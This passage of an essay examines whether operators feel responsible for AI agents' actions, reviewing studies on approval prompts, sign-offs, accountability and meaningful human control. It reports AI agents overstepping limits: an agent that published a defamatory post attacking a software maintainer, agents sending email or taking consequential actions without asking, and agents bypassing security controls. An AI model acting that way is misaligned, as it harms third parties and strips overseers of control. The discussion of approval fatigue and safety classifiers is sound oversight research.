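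When the agent reported that its post had been badly received, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They also wrote to the agent that "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out".

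Parts of this sound like someone disowning an act. The operator wrote that they did not know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to write the post, as if explaining a colleague's behaviour. Calling the project an experiment makes the operator an observer. It also gives the harm a more respectable name, which Bandura describes as one way people excuse themselves. The "if" in the apology leaves open whether Shambaugh was harmed.

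But the operator also wrote "we", and admitted to supervising very little. Someone apologising to an angry public, and perhaps worried about a lawsuit, might choose guarded words even if they felt terrible. Staying anonymous avoided accountability, but it also protected the operator from harassment.

The operator's account may not be true. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post with little involvement from the operator, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the agent acted mostly on its own, the account may reveal how little responsibility the operator felt. If the operator directed the attack, they knew it was their own act and used the agent as cover. That would be closer to deliberate cheating through a machine than to a weakened sense of responsibility.

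Even if the operator was honest, the case can't show that the persona made them feel less responsible. They also supervised the agent very lightly, hid their identity and treated the whole thing as an experiment. Any of these might weaken a person's sense of responsibility, and someone who felt little responsibility to begin with might have chosen all of them. To isolate the persona's effect, we would need to know how the same person would have reacted if a nameless bug-fixing program had insulted Shambaugh. News coverage also selects for cases like this one, because an operator who immediately deletes an offensive post and apologises under their own name is unlikely to make the news.

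We can learn more from the case about how a persona can affect the agent. A persona file that rewards defiance is a plausible cause of a defiant blog post, although nobody has rerun the events with a milder file. The operator could have foreseen some of that risk, which is a reason to hold them responsible whether or not they felt responsible.

It also gives some reason to doubt that keeping operators informed will make them feel responsible. This agent reported comments on its work, and the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Approval requests, whose effects researchers have tested separately, can't do much to make someone feel responsible if they have told the agent to stop asking.

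### What people object to

Other users want their agents to ask more often, at least before certain actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
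| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files for a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent did more than the person would have authorised, even if it did it well.

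"Unauthorised" is debatable, because the task was to have the agent write and send the email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students wanted a final check before the agent did something irreversible that another person would see. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may have contributed to their unease.

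The student's reason, that they might have wanted to add or remove some context, suggests that they still thought of the email as theirs to get right. However, Pochampally and colleagues did not ask about felt responsibility, and a student might want a preview simply to avoid looking foolish.

It is harder to say whether users in general object more to unauthorised actions than to wrong output. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work, and found 6,623 instances. Problems with the limits of an agent's autonomy made up 15.7% of them, including a few complaints about agents that asked for permission too often. Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time accounted for 29.0%, and departing from instructions or plans for 26.8%. The study left out cases in which an agent wasn't capable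 of the task, so its figures can't show how complaints about overstepping compare with complaints about bad work.

Overstepping may still matter more than its share suggests. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated several kinds of overstepping as both serious and hard to notice, including bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking. Users can't feel responsible for a particular action they never find out about, whatever the interface looked like when they gave the instruction.

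Survey participants also described what they did, or would do, after a failure. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was supposed to, discarded the changes, redid the work by hand, and from then on checked every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions. Participants who had experienced a failure more often proposed better instructions or more checking, while those who only imagined one more often proposed restricting permissions.

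People who respond like this are at least treating the next failure as theirs to prevent. That is a useful part of responsibility, though it may come from self-interest, since the user loses time when the agent fails. It also doesn't show whether they would apologise to a third party. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, corrected the agent too, in a five-word message about acting more professionally.

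### Responsibility by contract

Users have usually agreed to be responsible, whether or not they feel that way. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Providers commonly gave users rights over the output and made them responsible for checking it and using it lawfully.

OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of the output but required them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub made users of its Copilot assistant responsible for ensuring that suggestions did not break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Under Anthropic's terms, users relied on "Actions", such as manipulating software, solely at their own risk, a condition written in capital letters. The terms also capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid.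 Cursor and Replit went further and required users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims.

OpenAI offered to indemnify business customers against some claims over output, unless they had ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

These contracts tie ownership of code to responsibility for checking it, but people can separate the two. The developers in Seo's study felt that the code was less theirs as the AI did more, yet terms like these would make them own and check all of it at every level of autonomy. Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when the tools mostly completed a programmer's own lines, but fits less well when an agent plans and carries out many changes under little supervision. A contract also can't settle whether it is fair to blame people for what they could hardly control.

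The terms also don't settle what an operator owes to other people. They govern the relationship between a user and a provider, and neither Shambaugh nor the landlord with the missing lease signed them. Agreeing to bear the risk also doesn't necessarily make a user feel responsible. Treude observes that these obligations rarely appear in the product, and that developers may see them only when they create an account. A developer could therefore approve an agent's changes every day for a year without being reminded that she had agreed to check them.

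## Trials of sign-offs, approval requests and prompts to reflect

Terms of service usually ask users to accept responsibility once, before they have given an agent anything to do. Designers can also ask during use, by having users sign a statement, approve each action, or stop and think before continuing. Any of these steps might make users feel responsible for the outcome. These steps might instead make users more careful without changing how responsible they feel, or only create a record that they agreed, which could help settle a later dispute but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

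### A responsibility adviser for armed robots

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed an unusually thorough sign-off for robots that could fire without a person approving each shot. Critics had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a robot did. Arkin and colleagues thought designers could solve this by making the assignment of responsibility explicit at every step, using software they called a responsibility advisor.

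Before a mission, the operator enters her name, military ID number and the date of her latest training, and the system checks them. She picks a mission from a list that her commander has approved. The adviser then shows her, one at a time and in plain language, the mission's obligations, which are the conditions under which the robot must fire. She clicks to confirm she is familiar with each one, then sees related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them. She does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

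The design makes it harder to make the robot fire against its rules than to stop it from firing. Before the robot takes a shot that its rules forbid, two authorised people must give the order separately, and the operator must tick off an explanation of every rule she is about to break. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. She can stop the robot from firing without a second person or an explanation. An email agent could work the same way, with permanent deletion made slow and cancelling made quick, which would protect the lease whether or not it made anyone feel responsible.

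In the 2009 test of the adviser, an experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios. One re-enacted a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the adviser correctly displayed the rule against firing near cultural property. The test showed that the software could find the right text, but not how the text would affect a real operator. Arkin and colleagues were also testing whether the adviser made users follow the laws of war more closely. Those experiments would measure compliance, which could improve just because users had recently read the rules.

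They write that inspecting and acknowledging each obligation "results in responsibility acceptance". This is true in the sense that the operator can't later deny having seen the rules. But someone who has clicked through twenty screens may feel responsible for the mission, or may just feel that she has finished the paperwork.

### Having to explain one's decisions

Psychologists have tested the simpler approach of telling people that they will have to account for their actions. Much of this work concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a computer's prompts instead of looking for other information.

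Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured this bias in a simulated flight task with 80 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments never were. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

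Afterwards, the students answered a questionnaire about how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Their answers are closer to a measure of felt responsibility than an error count is, though a student could report off-loading responsibility simply because the aid had taken over part of the work.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that an automated aid had overlooked and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. So expecting to explain oneself can change behaviour, at least for the length of an experiment. It is less clear that people felt more responsible, because someone may check the gauges more often just to avoid the embarrassment of explaining a mistake.

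In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors.

Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so having to answer to an experimenter as well may add little. The researchers looked for the link with felt accountability only after seeing the main result, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Still, this is rare evidence that feeling accountable goes with more careful supervision. It also suggests that designers can't count on making people feel accountable by telling them they will be questioned later.

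Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to make people feel accountable without a researcher watching over them, and to measure that feeling. Forty people played a resource-management game with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that the people who expected to justify themselves shared more. The players' scores and the partner's scores also differed between the groups, but their combined scores did not differ reliably.

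Wilkins measured accountability by asking participants afterwards how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer, and found no reliable difference between the groups. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. The question is also a doubtful measure, since someone can feel fully answerable for a decision but unprepared to defend it. And people who believe that nobody is collecting data may care less about the game, so the difference in sharing may not be due to accountability.

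### Signing before or after

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They reasoned that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

Three experiments tested whether people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom. In two of them, with 101 and 60 students, the students filled in a mock tax form about their earnings from a task and their travel expenses. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more, or 10.3%, than those who signed at the bottom. This looked like honesty, because drivers who want a cheaper policy have a reason to report fewer miles. Governments tried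 to apply the idea to their own forms.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, then ran six experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. In the first, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total for a chance to win money. Honest reports would have averaged about 13. People who signed first reported 14.76 on average and the others 14.48, so both groups seem to have cheated a little. The sixth repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people. Signing first did not reliably change how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what expenses they claimed. The 2012 team took part in the new experiments and now doubted their own results.

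Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, so they suspected that the random assignment had failed. They posted the data online, where anonymous researchers found a more serious problem and published their findings with Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research.

Real mileages should cluster around a typical amount, but these were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher. People often round large numbers when writing them down, but the readings from the experiment showed no sign of rounding. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font, and each of these tended to equal a reading from the other half plus up to 1,000 miles. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but couldn't tell from the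 file who. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*. Data Colada later raised concerns about the first laboratory experiment too, in *Clusterfake*.

The failed replications are good evidence against moving the signature box, but Kristal and colleagues stress that they provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing at all. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023), an honesty oath cut the odds of dishonest behaviour by about a fifth. If 50% of a group would cheat without the oath, about 44% would cheat after taking it. In one of the studies, the oath increased dishonesty, possibly because people resented having to take it.

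A declaration about an agent is also harder to keep than a promise to be honest. Someone filling in an expense form knows her true expenses and only has to report them, but an operator who types her name under "I accept responsibility" can't promise what the agent will do unless she knows enough about it to predict its mistakes. These experiments also measured how much people cheated, so even a strong effect would not have shown that signing made anyone feel more responsible.

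### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also have people think about a decision before the computer makes it. This could help them feel responsible, since Didion and colleagues found that people can judge that they caused an outcome even without an immediate feeling that they did.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in an experiment with 199 people, who received AI advice on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ones that just displayed a suggestion and an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who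 enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Explanations are easier for users to tolerate, but they don't prevent overreliance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI more without making the joint decisions more accurate, partly because people also followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

An agent may make hundreds of choices in one task, and an operator who had to work out her own answer to each would save no time by using the agent. One solution is to have her think about the plan instead. Wheeler and colleagues describe an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well the user and agent performed together, and whether the user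 trusted the agent when she should. This supports involving people in both planning and execution, though performance and trust are not the same as felt responsibility.

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept some oversight or the final say.

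However, people may not slow down for risky actions unless the interface makes them. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students completed 16 tasks on a website, 50 of them with an AI assistant. The researchers found no sign that students avoided delegating riskier operations, such as deleting a user. Deleting a made-up user does no real harm, though, so the same students might take more care with their own files. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between individuals. If habits differ this much, the same prompt may help some operators and only irritate others.

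### Requests that people approve without reading

Permission prompts, which ask the operator to approve an action before the agent takes it, are much more common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. This led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

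According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval requests. This doesn't show whether they read them, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

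It seems clear that most testers were not really reviewing the commands. The decline over a session suggests that frequent requests become routine, but testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. The testers also had none of their own work to lose, so they may have looked less carefully than an operator would at a command that could delete her thesis.

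But real users don't seem much keener on checking. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of other Anthropic research, use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. Some experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, and others may just have tired of clicking.

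Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans arrive less often, describe the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, and come early enough for them to change it. But users may also reject a plan over a matter of taste, whereas a command usually needs rejecting only if it is dangerous or mistaken. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans. To measure that, researchers would need to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the commands.

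Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that auto mode missed, so adding their approval would have raised the total to 943.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

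The company did not report how responsible the testers felt for the commands they approved. Someone who clicks "yes" to everything might feel little responsibility for any of it, in which case removing the prompts would do little harm. Or clicking might remind her that she is in charge even when she doesn't read the prompts, and she would lose that reminder with an agent that works silently for hours.

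### What each device changed

Few of these trials measured felt responsibility, and some only assumed that it would follow from the operator's agreement:

| Device | What it asks of the operator | What researchers measured | Result | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility adviser | Read and accept the rules, then type her name | Whether the right rules appeared | They did | Assumed |
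| Accountability in simulated flight (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) | Expect to justify her performance | Errors in using an automated aid | Fewer errors | Inferred from behaviour |
| Accountability for pilots | Expect to justify her performance | Errors and checking | No significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable did better | Measured by self-report |
| Interview after a game | Expect to explain her decisions | Sharing, scores and readiness to justify decisions | More sharing, no reliable change in readiness | Measured indirectly |
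| Signature at the top of a form | Sign before reporting instead of after | Cheating | No benefit in six experiments | Assumed, if considered at all |
| Honesty oath | Promise to be honest | Cheating | Slightly less cheating overall | Inferred from behaviour |
| Cognitive forcing | Decide first, wait, or ask for advice | Reliance on wrong advice | Less reliance, but users disliked it | Not measured |
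| Permission prompts | Approve each action | Refusal of a planted dangerous command | 13.6% refused | Not reported |
| Plan approval | Approve the agent's plan | Share of plans rejected | 39% rejected | Not reported |

Cognitive forcing and the students' accountability in simulated flight had the clearest benefits, and both are hard to satisfy without thinking. A person who must give her own answer first has to think of one, and a person who expects questions about her decisions has a reason to remember why she made them. The explicit rules in the die game kept more people honest than the dial did, perhaps for a similar reason, since participants had to spell out what they wanted. But an operator can complete a permission prompt or a signature box without forming any view of what will happen.

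This suggests replacing many small requests with a few questions the operator must answer in her own words. Before it starts on the inbox, for example, the agent could ask which kinds of email she needs to keep. Answering "anything with a signature" would change what the agent does, whereas clicking "OK" on the three-hundredth deletion would not. She would also find it harder to claim afterwards that she had no part in choosing what to keep. But the agent would have to reserve such questions for work that can't be undone. If it asked one every morning, she would probably start pasting in the previous day's answer.

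## Feeling responsible without enough control

Suppose the email agent asks the operator what to keep, and after some thought she answers "anything with a signature". It deletes the lease anyway, because the signed copy is a scan and the agent can read only text. She could not have known this or stopped the deletion. Yet because she chose the rule herself, she may feel more responsible for the loss than if she had clicked "OK" without reading.

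One objection to designing for felt responsibility is that it may be unfair to operators. A question, a signature box or a plainer persona might make an operator feel responsible without helping her foresee or prevent harm. She would then bear guilt, and perhaps other burdens, that should fall on somebody else. People can suffer badly over harm they couldn't prevent, as some drone crews have.

Control and felt responsibility can vary separately, which gives four possible cases:

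| | She feels responsible | She doesn't feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| She could have foreseen and prevented the harm | Well matched: she skims the agent's list of deletions, misses the lease, and accepts that she should have read more carefully. | Badly matched: she leaves the list and its undo button unopened for thirty days, then blames the agent. |
| She could not have foreseen or prevented it | Badly matched: an overnight update makes the agent delete scans. She had signed "I accept responsibility", so she blames herself. | Well matched: her employer runs the agent on her account, with settings she can't see or change. It deletes a client's file, and she doesn't think of this as her doing. |

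A design that only strengthens the feeling of responsibility makes an operator feel more responsible without giving her more control. This corrects a mistake if she had the means to prevent a loss and ignored them, but creates one if she lacked those means. A study that measures only how responsible people feel can't distinguish the two cases, because ratings rise in both.

### The moral crumple zone

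*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of what a stall requires. Another tried to push it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered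 the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if the right response had caused the problem. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice in flying by hand. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so on paper only the pilot can have failed. She doesn't clear the crew of blame. She thinks they had enough information to recover, but that the system had left them badly placed to use it.

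Blame doesn't always stay with the people in the crumple zone. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court thought the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks, including the icing and inadequate pilot training. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had acquitted both in 2023 because it found errors but no certain causal link. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal. The ruling doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. It also came 17 years after the crash, and few people who lose a lease will get an official investigation.

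Felt responsibility can help create a crumple zone. Elish warns that people who blame themselves may not use their legal rights. An operator who blames herself for a hidden flaw may never complain to the company, which then has less reason to fix it. Others may blame her too. The mock jurors moved much of an AI's share of the fault to the victim or user.

A sign-off can make this worse if it gives only the appearance of control. Elish describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click gives a driver real control if she has time to check the next lane, but otherwise it mainly records that she agreed.

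### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge and control as the two conditions for holding someone responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a version in which a person must know the facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Matthias notes that even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

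Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Matthias calls it a *responsibility gap* when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it. He thinks it would be unjust to fill the gap by blaming people anyway, but he doesn't expect society to give up the machines. The employee in the last cell of the table is right not to feel responsible, but her client has still lost a file. If her employer and the developer couldn't have foreseen the loss either, there may be nobody to blame.

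AI agents can be hard to predict in a similar way. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, could edit its own persona file.

The argument works better for particular actions than for risks. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict this delay, but it could predict that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias rejects this answer because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. But a person doesn't need certainty to be responsible for taking a risk. If an operator knows her agent deletes something important in 30 inboxes out of 100 and uses it anyway, she can hardly excuse herself by saying she didn't know it would delete the lease. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. The gap is therefore widest when people could foresee neither the action nor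 the risk.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent such gaps. *Meaningful human control* began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, made by people who wanted humans, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this control doesn't require a person to approve every action, and that having someone there to press a button isn't enough. They propose two necessary conditions for it.

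The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. For example, one image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

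An email agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it deletes every thread more than two years old, and the operator has 1,000 such threads, of which 995 are junk. It will be right 99.5% of the time without responding to whether she needs a thread. To track her reasons, it would have to keep any of those threads if she needed it.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. She must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for two people to meet one requirement each. For example, a developer might know that the agent can't read scans but assume that users will check its deletions, while the operator might know that she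 will have to answer to her landlord but assume that the agent can read anything. Telling the operator that the agent can't read scans would help, and so would making the developer recognise his own responsibility. Making the operator feel more responsible wouldn't close the gap, because she already accepts that she must answer for the result.

Felt responsibility is still part of this account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders don't see its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties are. They want someone who is motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

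They also think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. The email operator could try the agent on copies of a few files, including a scan, before giving it access to her inbox. If she has no reasonable way to discover the flaw, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

Their conditions leave some difficult questions open, such as whose reasons the system should track and how reliably, and people may not be able to meet them with every system. Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that AI weapons narrow an operator's room for moral judgement. The software sifts the data and suggests targets within seconds, leaving the operator with limited options.

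In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) warns that testing can train operators to defer to a weapon system, even when they have plenty of time to decide. Developers test the system together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until they comply. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a targeting system whenever something that looks like a school bus, but isn't one, appears beside the target. Removing the misleading information makes the testers' decisions more accurate, but also makes them more likely to accept whatever the machine recommends.

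An operator who looks at a screen and approves a machine's target may feel that she made the decision. But her approval adds protection only if she can notice when the machine is wrong. An email company could create the same problem by leaving attachments out of its deletion summaries because reading about them slows people down. Its users would approve summaries faster, and usually correctly, but they would miss a lease attached to an email that was about to be deleted.

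### Is feeling in control evidence of control?

Tiebosch (2024) proposes in the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* that if meaningful control is hard to verify, the operator's sense of agency might serve as evidence of it. The proposal relies partly on the game in which players felt more agency over a moving dot when the computer ignored their wrong commands. That result is strange if control means that the computer obeys the player's commands, but less strange if it means that the computer tracks the player's reasons.

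Tiebosch draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ranking of reasons, from immediate ones, such as wanting to lock a door, to more general ones, such as not wanting a burglary. Under their suggested rule, a system should act on an immediate reason unless it conflicts with a more general one. A player who presses the wrong key presumably cares more about reaching the target than about having that key press obeyed. The rule could also explain why people feel less agency when a system simply supplies the end result. If there are several good ways to reach the goal, the system has overridden the person's choice among them for no good reason.

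The rule fits both findings, but Tiebosch applied it after the fact, and the experiments measured agency and performance rather than tracking. Tracking depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances, while a person's feeling of control depends mostly on what she has seen it do. An operator whose agent deletes emails by age might feel in control for months, until it deletes an old one she needs.

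People can also feel agency without control, as they did when their avatars spoke unprompted. Control doesn't always strengthen the feeling, either. In Didion and colleagues' ghost game, choosing the direction made no detectable difference to players' time estimates. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative work with AI, measures the sense of agency as a subjective experience because the feeling doesn't reliably match what each person contributed.

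A more cautious approach is to treat the feeling as one measure among several. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had participants play a doctor in a simulated pandemic, working with an AI agent to decide which patients should get scarce hospital beds. The agent gave advice, handled the patients the participant assigned to it, or handled all of them by itself on the participant's instructions. The researchers propose measuring *subjective control* (the control people experience) alongside *normative control* (whether the team follows official guidelines) and *moral control* (whether it acts on the person's own values).

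Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and complied better with ethical guidelines when the agent advised them or handled only some of the patients. When it worked alone, they reported a lower moral load. Engagement and control changed in the same direction, so how engaged people felt would have been a reasonable guide to how much control they had. But none of the three designs was meant to increase that feeling while leaving control unchanged, which is the case that most worries critics.

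To assess subjective control, Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest showing people key moments again and asking whether they had enough time, information and skill. This is more useful than asking only whether they felt in control, because an investigator can check some of the answers. For example, if the log shows that 300 deletions took four seconds, an operator who thinks she had time to review them is mistaken.

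A sense of agency also doesn't guarantee that people will use the control they have. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars. Respondents generally accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

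An operator who can't control each action may still have controlled the decision to use the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this operator to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result.

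People can control fast systems this way too. Davidovic describes Aegis, a naval weapon system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once. Its commander decides in advance how much autonomy it should have against each kind of threat, so she doesn't have to make every decision herself. The email operator could forbid permanent deletion before she walks away. If she understands that option and chooses to allow permanent deletion, it is fair for her to feel responsible for that choice.

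However, her sense of responsibility should match what she chose. She would be right to think "I let it delete files permanently," but "I destroyed the lease" would exaggerate her part. A designer could encourage the accurate thought by reminding her which permissions she has granted, instead of putting her name on every deletion.

How responsible she should feel also depends on the risk she could have foreseen. If the company advertised a rate of one serious mistake per 100,000 inboxes and hid a flaw, she may still owe her landlord an apology and a new copy, but she has much less reason for guilt than if she had known the risk was high. She might feel terrible anyway, like the blameless lorry driver, but that isn't a reason for a designer to try to make her feel that way.

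This reply also doesn't apply to people who had no real choice. If a firm requires its staff to use an agent, the managers who introduced it should feel responsible for that decision. Even someone who chooses freely may know only what the developer tells her about the agent, so her responsibility for using it doesn't remove the developer's responsibility for how it works.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

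European law deals with the problem mainly by requiring control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary email agent would usually not count as high-risk.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Article 14 requires that the design enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data,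 at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

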